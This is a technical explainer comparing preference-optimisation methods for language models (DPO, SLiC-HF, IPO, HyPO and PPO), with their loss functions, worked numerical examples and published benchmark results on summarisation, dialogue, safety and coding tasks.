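Training steps in the opposite direction, which pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The weight σ(−βm) sets the strength of the push. It equals the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the opposite of the recorded label, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the most weight. (An appendix of the DPO paper prints the gradient with the sign inside σ reversed, which would favour the pairs already ranked correctly. The version in the main text is the right one.)

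| Margin m | Change in odds, e^m | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/22,000 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.007 | 10⁻¹¹ |

At β = 0.1 and a margin of 10, the odds have shifted by a factor of 22,000, but the gradient weight is still more than half its starting value. At a margin of 50, it has fallen to about 1% of that value. The shift in odds at a margin of 10 is so large because it accumulates over many tokens. If both responses have 48 tokens and contribute equally to the margin, the probability of a typical token has changed by only about a tenth.

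When raters disagree about a pair, their labels push the margin m in opposite directions. If eight labels in ten favour y_w, the upward push is proportional to 0.8 · σ(−βm) and the downward push to 0.2 · σ(βm). These are equal when σ(βm) = 0.8, so the margin settles where the implied preference matches the raters' split. If every label agrees, nothing pushes the margin back down, and Azar and colleagues' objection starts from this case.

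DPO, like RLOO and GRPO, gives every token of a response the same weight. But when both responses in a pair begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, so only the tokens from the first difference onwards contribute to the update.

The reference model appears in the gradient only inside the weight. Without the weight, each pair would push the policy in the same direction whatever the reference model, and the push would never weaken. Rafailov and colleagues tried this in a baseline they call unlikelihood, which raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), with a coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second part. When the coefficient is 1, the gradient is DPO's with the weight and β replaced by a constant. The trained model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted almost entirely of the word "when". The researchers attribute this to unconstrained minimisation. A log-probability has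 no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling as the rejected response becomes less likely.

The DPO paper cites this result as evidence for the weight. It's good evidence that the push has to fade, but the baseline removes both the weight and the reference model, so it doesn't show whether the fading must depend on a reference model. The main loss term in SLiC-HF contains no reference model, and its push still stops completely.

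### The SLiC-HF loss

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) developed sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. They used no human preferences and wanted to fix a weakness of imitation training. A summarisation dataset usually contains one target summary per document, so the model learns to give plausible summaries a high probability but gets no direct training in telling better ones from worse. One symptom was that beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate texts and outputs the most probable one, produced worse summaries when the number of candidates rose past a certain point.

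SLiC adds a third training stage after pretraining and fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model writes several candidates for each document, and each candidate is compared with the human-written target using a similarity measure based on the model's internal representations. The loss then raises the probability of the more similar candidates relative to the less similar ones. Zhao and colleagues tested four such losses on four summarisation datasets. A simple hinge loss on pairs did best, improving a standard measure of word overlap with the targets by 4.3%, against 3.5% to 3.6% for the others. The differences are small, but they suggest the order of the candidates carries most of the useful information.

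Much the same team then replaced the similarity measure with human preferences and called the result SLiC-HF. For one pair, the loss that Zhao and colleagues used is

max(0, δ − [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)]) − λ log π(y_t).

The square brackets contain the raw margin, which involves no reference model. The constant δ is the target for the raw margin and was 1.0 in the experiments. (It appears as β in part of the paper, but is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The second term is a cross-entropy loss on a target text y_t, weighted by λ.

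In the earlier pair, the preferred response has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so the raw margin is −2 and, with δ = 1, the hinge term is 1 + 2 = 3. Each unit added to the raw margin lowers the term by one, so the gradient with respect to the margin is constant until the margin reaches 1 and the term reaches zero. At that point the preferred response is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. If the log-probabilities go on to reach −39 and −41, the raw margin is 2 and the term is still max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. Once the margin exceeds δ, the hinge term gives no gradient for this pair unless later updates bring the margin back below δ.

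The cross-entropy term always contributes a gradient. It is the ordinary imitation loss from fine-tuning, which has already made it low, so it rises if the policy drifts away from the target texts. SLiC-HF uses this term instead of a KL penalty, so its loss needs no reference model. The target can be a human-written summary or the best of the fine-tuned model's own candidates, and the choice made little difference.

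In the 2022 experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared two regularisers: cross-entropy and a KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, computed at each token of the target text. Both improved the overlap score by 4.1%, compared with 3.5% without a regulariser. The hinge loss seems to restrain the policy a good deal by itself, because its gradient is zero once the preferred text leads by the required margin. However, the candidates in these experiments came from the fine-tuned model, and the labels favoured text close to a human summary. Training on human preferences between other models' responses could move a policy much further from the fine-tuned model.

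Cross-entropy on stored text is also a different penalty from the one in RLHF. The RLHF penalty is an average over what the policy writes, so it rises when the policy produces new kinds of text, whereas cross-entropy mainly rises when the stored texts become less likely. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model half the time and otherwise writes one string of gibberish, to which the reference model gives a log-probability of −200. The KL divergence from the reference model is then about 99, a huge penalty. But the probability of each target text has only halved, which adds 0.69 to its cross-entropy, a small change for a text whose log-probability is around −40. DPO evaluates the reference model only on the stored pairs, so it doesn't measure the policy's own output during training either.

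### Stored pairs or fresh samples

Zhao and colleagues had 64,000 comparisons for training SLiC-HF-direct, the variant that learns from stored human pairs. This variant needs almost the same engineering as fine-tuning.

The sampled variant, called sample-and-rank, needs another model to judge the eight summaries that the fine-tuned model writes for each post. SLiC-HF trains two kinds of language model on the human labels to do this. The *reward model* reads one summary and answers "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" is the summary's score. The *ranking model* reads two summaries and answers "A" or "B".

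The ranking model compares candidates in a knockout tournament. With four candidates, it compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then the two winners. Eight candidates take seven comparisons, each of which yields one training pair. The ranking model matched held-out human labels 73.2% of the time, and the reward model 71.3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the ranking model avoids the noise introduced by converting comparisons into separate scores. It also avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption, because its answers do not have to fit a single score per summary.

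This variant is still offline, but it has the advantage of using pairs that resemble what the policy would write. However, a model now labels them, and it is wrong on more than a quarter of human comparisons. Only the direct variant trains without any auxiliary model. DPO on stored human pairs needs just one, the reference model, for its log-probabilities.

### The same pair under both losses

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two losses in a common notation. Both reduce a pair to a single gap in log-probability and decrease as that gap grows. Zhao's monograph uses a general template for such methods, in which each response gets a score that depends on the policy and the loss is a decreasing function of the difference between the two scores. In DPO the score is β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] and the function is logistic. In SLiC-HF the score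 is log π(y) and the function is a hinge, with the imitation term added separately. An engineer can train with either loss using supervised learning tools, on shuffled batches of fixed examples.

The following table tracks the example pair through training, with β = 0.1 for DPO and δ = 1 for SLiC-HF. The hinge columns leave out the imitation term.

| log π(y_w), log π(y_l) | Raw margin | Margin m | Hinge loss | Hinge push | DPO loss | DPO weight |
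|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40, −38 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| −39.5, −39.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| −39, −41 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.513 | 0.40 |
| −38, −66 | 28 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

DPO measures each pair's margin relative to the reference model, so every pair starts at zero with the same weight, whichever response the reference model prefers. In SLiC-HF, the starting margin depends on the raw probabilities. If the fine-tuned model already makes the preferred response ten times as likely as the rejected one, the log-probability margin is 2.3 and the hinge loss has zero gradient from the first step.

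Length matters for the same reason. Suppose the preferred response has 40 tokens, the rejected one has 20, and the average log-probability per token is −1 in both. The raw margin starts at −20, and the hinge loss keeps raising it until the longer response is more probable than the shorter one. In DPO, the reference model's log-probabilities cancel this initial difference. Liu and colleagues also describe RRHF, a contemporary method that divides each response's log-probability by its length. The raw margin may have contributed to the increase in summary length that Zhao and colleagues saw with SLiC-HF-direct, although they attributed the increase to the unfamiliar source of the pairs and did not test this explanation.

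The two losses also treat disagreement between labels differently. If eight labels in ten favour y_w and β is 0.1, DPO settles at a margin of 13.9. SLiC-HF's average hinge loss falls until the raw margin reaches δ and rises beyond it, because only the two dissenting labels still add to the loss there. Leaving the imitation term aside, the minimum is exactly at δ whether the majority is 51% or 99%. SLiC-HF therefore learns which response most people prefer, but not how large the majority is. DPO does learn this, because the gradient from the agreeing labels shrinks gradually as the margin grows, and the margin settles where the opposing labels balance it.

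## Did offline training match actor-critic RLHF?

In 2023, DPO and SLiC-HF did at least as well as the PPO models their developers compared them with. Those comparisons used short texts and policies of at most 6 billion parameters, and at least some of the PPO models were weak. In 2024, better-tuned PPO scored slightly higher than offline training on general benchmarks and much higher on programming problems. Part of the difference seems to come from training on the policy's own responses, which offline methods avoid by design.

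### Film reviews with a known reward

Rafailov and colleagues' most controlled experiment used IMDb film reviews. GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model, received the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how well each policy did. After fine-tuning the model on reviews, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set. In each pair, the preferred response was the one the classifier scored as more positive.

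A policy can often get more reward by moving further from the reference model, so the researchers plotted average reward against KL divergence from that model. They did 22 training runs across all methods, with four values of β for DPO (from 0.05 to 5) and four target divergences for PPO (from 3 to 12), and measured each policy every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat PPO runs that used the classifier's true score instead of a learned reward model's score.

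That last result mostly shows that the PPO runs stopped short of their optimum. The optimal policy π* earns the highest reward possible at its own KL divergence, so a PPO run that fully optimised the true reward would lie on the best achievable curve, and DPO could at most match it. The researchers had tried both an off-the-shelf implementation and a version with normalised rewards and further tuning, so default settings can't be the whole explanation. DPO was easier to optimise on this task, but a better PPO run could have matched it.

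### Summaries, news and dialogue

For Reddit summaries, DPO and PPO both started from the same supervised version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which CarperAI had released with its RLHF library. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO about 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. The researchers had hardly tuned β for DPO.

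Human raters and GPT-4, using two versions of its prompt, also compared several sets of summaries directly with those PPO produced at temperature 0. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important points, and the concise prompt also asked GPT-4 to penalise unnecessary detail.

| Summaries compared with PPO's | GPT-4, simple | GPT-4, concise | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
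| Supervised model, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

People preferred DPO 58% of the time, in a comparison for which the researchers list 272 respondents. If that means 272 independent votes, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 64%, so the lead is probably real but could be small. GPT-4's preference depended on the prompt, and PPO came out ahead with the simple one. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because, with the simple one, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. That is a reasonable choice, but changing the prompt moved DPO's score by 7 points, more than the 4-point gap between 61% and 57%.

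The second row suggests that this PPO model was a fairly weak baseline. People still preferred the supervised model's summaries 43% of the time, so PPO had improved only modestly on its starting point. Huang and colleagues' best PPO policy beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, compared with 57% for this model, although they used a different judge.

Without further training, the same policies then summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. At temperature 0, DPO's win rate against the original human-written summaries was 0.36 and PPO's was 0.26. At temperature 0.25, the rates were 0.31 and 0.23. Both policies usually lost, but DPO kept its lead on unfamiliar material even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, which might have been expected to help it generalise better.

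The dialogue experiment contains no real comparison with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained the open model Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. They also tested a publicly available PPO model, but found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses to each query from a supervised model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did at least as well as this computationally demanding procedure.

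### SLiC-HF against OpenAI's summaries

Zhao and colleagues used a 770-million-parameter policy on the same Reddit task. Their automatic score was how often their 11-billion-parameter ranking model rated the policy's summary above the human-written one.

| Training | Average words | Win rate by ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written summaries | 27.1 | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.6 | 45.0% |
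| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF, sampled pairs | 38.0 | 86.2% |

These scores are biased towards SLiC-HF, because the ranking model that produced them also labelled the sampled pairs and chose the checkpoint for the direct variant. The method in the third row is a fairer comparison. It used the same model to pick the best of eight samples but trained only by imitation, and it reached 65.4%. Learning from the contrast with worse samples seems to have helped a good deal. Human raters also favoured SLiC-HF, picking its summary from a set of four 73% of the time across 100 posts.

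Some of the gain may simply come from longer summaries, which can include more of the post. The direct variant's summaries kept growing during training, and even at the checkpoint in the table they were 74% longer than the supervised model's and about 50% longer than the human-written ones. The sampled variant's were only slightly shorter.

Raters compared SLiC-HF's summaries with those OpenAI had released from its 6-billion-parameter PPO policy. SLiC-HF won 66% to 34% when the ranking model had labelled its training pairs. When a reward model had scored the samples instead, its 56% to 44% lead was not statistically significant.

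The supervised model that SLiC-HF started from had already beaten OpenAI's supervised model by the same 56% to 44%, again without statistical significance, so the reward-model variant may only have kept its initial lead. SLiC-HF's summaries were also longer than PPO's (37 to 38 words compared with 33), and at equal length the two methods had similar win rates. Still, SLiC-HF matched OpenAI's policy with a model about an eighth of the size. But the two systems also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the result can't isolate the effect of offline training.

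### PPO after more tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed how much the quality of the PPO implementation matters in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, where they improved it one step at a time. They rescaled the advantages within each batch to a common mean and spread, enlarged the batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy by taking a moving average of the policy's weights. One of their tests was APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of problems that CodeLlama-34B, a programming model with 34 billion parameters, solved in at least one of five attempts.

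| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With rescaled advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| And larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| And a moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

The basic version of PPO did less than half as well as the model it started from, but the tuned version beat that model at every level. A researcher who had stopped after testing the basic version would have concluded that PPO doesn't work for code.

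Tuning mattered much less in dialogue. On Anthropic's data, with Llama 2 7B, an independent reward model gave average scores of 0.706 to basic PPO, 0.718 to tuned PPO and 0.611 to DPO. GPT-4 preferred the tuned PPO's responses in 42% of direct comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. The two methods were almost level against the dataset's preferred responses, which PPO beat 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

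DPO's results depended heavily on where its training pairs came from. On SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately, Xu and colleagues started with a model that gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5%, but DPO raised it to only 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the dataset before applying DPO brought the rate to 71.8%, because it made the model more familiar with the kind of text in the pairs. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but made the model much less helpful. Zhao and colleagues had suspected that a similar mismatch between model and training text made their direct variant unstable.

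The largest gap appeared on CodeContest, a set of harder programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them with the public tests and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the supervised model 15.2% and DPO none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model produced mostly meaningless fragments of code. This looks like a failed run, and other settings might have avoided it. The comparison also gave PPO a large advantage, because the programming tests scored every program its policy wrote, while DPO trained only on stored pairs of correct and incorrect programs. The result shows the value of online training with a nearly perfect reward, which most preference data doesn't provide.

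Xu and colleagues tried to narrow this difference on APPS by having the base model write five programs per problem and using the tests to label them for DPO. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, fewer than both PPO and its own supervised starting point. Their claim that PPO beat the alternatives in all cases is slightly too strong, because with a 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning alone solved 30.0% of the introductory problems, compared with 29.4% for PPO, and was also marginally ahead on the harder ones.

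### A broader comparison

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* is a broader study and finds a smaller difference. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, with both methods on each of five preference datasets. They capped each dataset at 60,908 pairs and trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used. Each score below is an average across several categories of ability, measured with 11 benchmarks.

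| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the worst datasets left the model below its supervised starting point of 56.8. A team with a fixed budget would probably gain more from better preference pairs than from switching to PPO.

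The gap between PPO and DPO also varied widely by skill. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, and its models more often worked through a problem step by step before answering. DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where its models scored 79.4 and DPO's scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

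PPO can also benefit from a better reward model without changing the policy's size. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised the UltraFeedback average from 62.2 to 62.8, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%. The results with Llama 3 8B followed the same order, at 64.1 for DPO, 64.9 for PPO and 65.8 for PPO with the large reward model. (A sentence in the paper gives DPO the lead there, but the scores contradict it.)

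### The same loss with and without online sampling

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, their use of a reward model and critic, and their source of responses, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed only how the training pairs were produced. They trained policies with the loss of IPO, a contrastive method related to DPO. The offline version learned from stored pairs. In the online version, the current policy generated two new responses to each prompt and a preference model selected the preferred one.

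The experiment used an 11-billion-parameter model to simulate human raters and relabel four public datasets, to provide a known standard of quality. The online version used its own 770-million-parameter preference model, the same size as the policy, instead of receiving the larger model's judgments directly. This preference model learned from the same relabelled pairs as the offline version, so neither version had more information about the simulated raters' preferences.

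Online training achieved higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence, and a higher peak win rate, on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning can't explain the gap, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline but only one configuration online. However, they did not equalise compute, and online training needs more of it. The policies were also small by the standards of 2024, and the raters were simulated.

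Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because the policy sees a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. The offline policy saw the same responses and labels as the online one but improved very little, except on Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't have to come from exactly the current policy. They seem to help most when they resemble what the policy would write at that point in training.

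Better responses did not solve the problem either. Training the offline policy on a dataset generated entirely by the final online policy improved it only slightly over its supervised starting point. Data helped most when it came from a policy close to the one about to be trained, much as it does in the first stage of an online run. SLiC-HF's sampled variant, the one that converged, uses pairs of this kind.

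The researchers also used the sign of the margin to predict which response in each stored pair was preferred. Offline policies were right for 60% to 70% of the pairs, and online policies for less than half. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, and among the offline policies, higher accuracy was not associated with better responses. The offline loss measures how well a policy separates stored responses, and this can improve without much change in the quality of the responses the policy writes.

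### Coverage of the response space

One theoretical explanation concerns responses that nobody has compared. As the earlier three-response example showed, DPO's loss on a pair, A and B, can stay the same while probability moves to a third response, C. Xu and colleagues give an extreme case in which the reference model never produces C. After training on a single pair, DPO can reach its minimum loss while giving C a probability of 0.9. PPO would never reach this result, because any probability on C makes the KL penalty infinite.

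This example relies on a preference that never varies. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that the problem remains when rewards are finite and DPO has learned them almost perfectly. Suppose that β = 1 and the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0.1 too low. The gap between them is still correct, so the error does not change the DPO loss. But each response has e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its optimal probability, so the remaining 9.5% has to go to C. If the reference model gives C a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

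Real language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, but a milder form of the effect still occurs. If the reference model gives C a probability of 10^(−40), the 9.5% on C adds about 8.5 to the KL divergence, which is a heavy penalty in RLHF that DPO never computes.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs *global coverage* to guarantee a good policy. This means that some constant C_glo satisfies

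π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y.

Under this condition, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to C_glo · √ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implicit reward on the reference model's responses. The condition applies to every possible policy, including one that always gives the rarest response, so C_glo must be at least one divided by the reference probability of that response. An ordinary summary with a log-probability of −40 puts C_glo above 10^17, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice for language models. Song and colleagues prove that IPO also needs global coverage.

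RLHF's guarantee requires the ratio to be bounded only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned rewards all lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β, since the reference model incurs no KL penalty and scores at least −R on the objective, while the optimal policy scores at most R − β · KL and at least as much as the reference model. The guarantee has the same form as DPO's, with the constant for this smaller region in place of C_glo. It is never worse than DPO's and can be far better, although the researchers acknowledge that the smaller constant can also be very large. The result shows how a gap between the two methods could arise, but not how wide it will be for a given model.

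If the missing penalty on new responses is really part of the problem, adding it back should help. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which combines the DPO loss on stored pairs with a KL penalty that it measures on fresh samples from the policy. The samples need no labels, so HyPO has neither a reward model nor a critic. These are the results for Reddit summaries, as averages over three random seeds:

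| Model | Method | Win rate by GPT-4 | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Policies trained with HyPO stayed closer to the reference model and wrote better summaries than those trained with DPO. HyPO's win rates were still below those that earlier work had reported for PPO, so the KL penalty probably accounts for only part of PPO's advantage. HyPO also requires sampling during training, which DPO was meant to avoid.

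In the shuffled-data experiment by Tang and colleagues, adding all the online responses to the dataset barely helped. This is compatible with the theory, because global coverage concerns every response the policy could give, and their dataset covered only those from one online run. The result still suggests that collecting more stored pairs is an inefficient remedy.

### A policy that cannot represent the optimum

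A real network can't represent every distribution that the derivation of DPO allows, because raising the probability of one response usually changes the probabilities of others. If no setting of the parameters gives the optimal policy, DPO is *misspecified*, meaning the model it fits can't reproduce the preferences behind the data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) cites a 2026 conference paper on this problem, *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it*.

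A policy with a single parameter θ is enough to show the effect. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and −2, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The policy multiplies these probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), then rescales them to sum to one. The margins of B over A and of C over B are therefore both θ. The corresponding reward gaps are 1 and −3, so no θ can fit both.

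DPO has to compromise between pairs, and the most frequent pairs influence the result most. The following table assumes unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. RLHF has an exact reward model but uses the same one-parameter policy as DPO.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
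| DPO, 90% of pairs compare A and B | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.52 | −0.73 | −0.82 |
| RLHF | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| Optimum without the restriction | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

With balanced data, DPO does almost as well as RLHF. When most pairs compare A and B, DPO raises θ to match people's preference for B, which raises the probability of C even more. The policy ends up giving C, the worst response, more than half the time, although the dataset includes every kind of pair and the labels are as informative as possible. A separate reward model can give each response its own score, so the mix of pairs doesn't bias it. PPO then evaluates the policy on its own responses, so a high probability of C lowers the average reward.

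This example exaggerates the problem, since a language model has billions of parameters. Reward models can be misspecified too, and PPO would then optimise the wrong target. Tang and colleagues found that the gap persisted when they scaled up the policy, which suggests that limited capacity explains at most part of it.

The same connection between responses can also be useful. If C had been the best response, training on the labels for A and B would have moved the policy towards it, even with no examples of C in the data. Song and colleagues construct a case where DPO raises the probability of an optimal response that is missing from the data while lowering both responses in the stored pairs. They offer this as an explanation for why the preferred response often becomes less likely during DPO training. In the third row of the table, A and B have also become less likely, but the probability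 has moved to the wrong response.

### Choices in practice

By 2024, different groups were using the two approaches. Xu and colleagues noted that PPO had produced the most successful commercial systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, while DPO often led academic benchmarks. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* lists TÜLU 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong models trained with DPO, and says the method is popular among open-source developers because it is easy to use. For the best overall performance, however, it recommends PPO with a large reward model and high-quality synthetic preference data. A 13-billion-parameter reward model did almost as well as the 70-billion one, which reduces the compute this recipe needs.

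Iterative DPO lies between offline DPO and PPO. The policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy as the reference model. On SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues reached a safety rate of 99.7% after two rounds, compared with 99.5% for PPO, but the answers remained much less helpful than PPO's. Although each round still trains offline on a fixed dataset, the method needs a reward model and new samples, so it saves less work than offline DPO.

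The case for online training is especially strong in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Online training can then use a reward that is close to correct, so stored preference pairs lose much of their advantage as a source of reliable labels. DeepSeek used this kind of online training for R1.

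## Why can DPO overfit when preferences are deterministic?

When every label favours the same response, no finite margin minimises DPO's loss. Azar and colleagues base their criticism of DPO on this case. They argue that β then no longer controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, so the policy overfits, meaning that it fits the recorded labels at the expense of staying near that model.

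### The logit in RLHF and DPO

Their argument starts from a general objective called ΨPO, short for Ψ-preference optimisation, which uses preference probabilities in place of rewards. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the policy should maximise

E[ Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′)) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The response y is sampled from the policy, and y′ is sampled from μ, the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of the true preference probability p*(y ≻ y′), and it determines how much each increase in that probability adds to the objective. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, so a gain of one percentage point adds the same amount whatever the starting probability.

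RLHF and DPO correspond to a different choice, the logit or log-odds:

Ψ(q) = log( q/(1 − q) ).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that y beats y′ are e^(r(y) − r(y′)), so

Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′)) = r(y) − r(y′).

Averaging over the rivals y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant that doesn't affect the optimum, so ΨPO becomes the RLHF objective, whose optimum DPO shares. The solution is the familiar one, with the average log-odds of winning in place of the reward:

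π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))] / β ),

where the average now runs only over y′.

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Going from a 50% preference to 80% raises it by 1.39, and so does going from 99% to 99.75%, because both steps multiply the odds by four. Azar and colleagues doubt that such a small gain near certainty should count for so much. The more serious problem is that the logit grows without bound as the preference probability q approaches 1, so at q = 1 the Bradley-Terry model can fit the preference only with an infinite reward gap.

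The KL penalty has an upper limit. A policy that always gives the response y has a divergence of −log π_ref(y), which is finite for any response the reference model can produce. With two responses at 50% each, the largest possible divergence is 0.69, so the penalty is at most 6.9 even when β = 10. No finite penalty can outweigh an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever β is.

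### Two responses and a uniform reference

Take responses A and B, let the reference model give each a probability of one half, and let p be the share of people who prefer A. DPO's loss is lowest where σ(βm) = p, so the optimal margin is

m = log( p/(1 − p) ) / β.

With a uniform reference, m is also the log-odds of A under the policy, which therefore gives A with probability σ(m).

| Share preferring A | Reward gap | A at β = 0.1 | A at β = 1 | A at β = 10 |
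|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.999999 | 0.8 | 0.535 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 − 10^(−20) | 0.99 | 0.613 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1 − 10^(−30) | 0.999 | 0.666 |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 1 − 10^(−60) | 0.999999 | 0.799 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Azar and colleagues write that the regularisation weakens as preferences become more deterministic. The last column shows this, but the weakening is very slow. If one person in a million prefers B, the policy at β = 10 still produces B a fifth of the time. For A's probability to reach 0.99, only about one person in 10^20 could prefer B, and B's probability falls to zero only when nobody prefers it.

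A strong penalty therefore works quite well when preferences are nearly deterministic, and fails only when they are unanimous. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the policy in this example chooses A almost every time even when a fifth of people disagree. The RLHF objective has the same solution when the reward is correct and the penalty is this weak, so this isn't overfitting.

Unanimity also may not justify an infinite reward gap. Suppose two summaries are identical except that one has a typo. Nearly everyone will prefer the clean one, but few people would call it vastly better. A preference probability measures how widely people agree, and the Bradley-Terry model converts this agreement into a strength of preference. The conversion works tolerably when raters differ at random about close cases, but it greatly exaggerates the difference when they all notice the same small flaw.

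### One label per pair

Preferences in a dataset often look deterministic, even though people are probably rarely unanimous, because a pair with only one label shows no disagreement. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, a single label has an 80% chance of favouring A and a 20% chance of favouring B. Either way, the observed preference is 100%, and the optimal policy always gives the response that won.

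Collecting more labels per pair reduces the problem only gradually. If each label has an 80% chance of favouring A, three labels will all favour A 51% of the time (0.8³ = 0.512) and all favour B just under 1% of the time. Ten labels will all favour A 11% of the time. Azar and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when there are extremely many possible prompts and responses, as with language models, because hardly any pair will then have more than a few labels.

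Overfitting can greatly lower the policy's score on the original objective, reward minus penalty. Suppose the true reward gap is 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference for A, and β = 10. The best policy gives A a probability of 0.535 and scores 0.72, while the untouched reference model scores 0.69. A policy that has fitted one correct label perfectly scores −5.5, and one that has fitted a wrong label perfectly scores −6.9. A β of 10 is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, but the optimum of the DPO loss moves it as far away as it can go.

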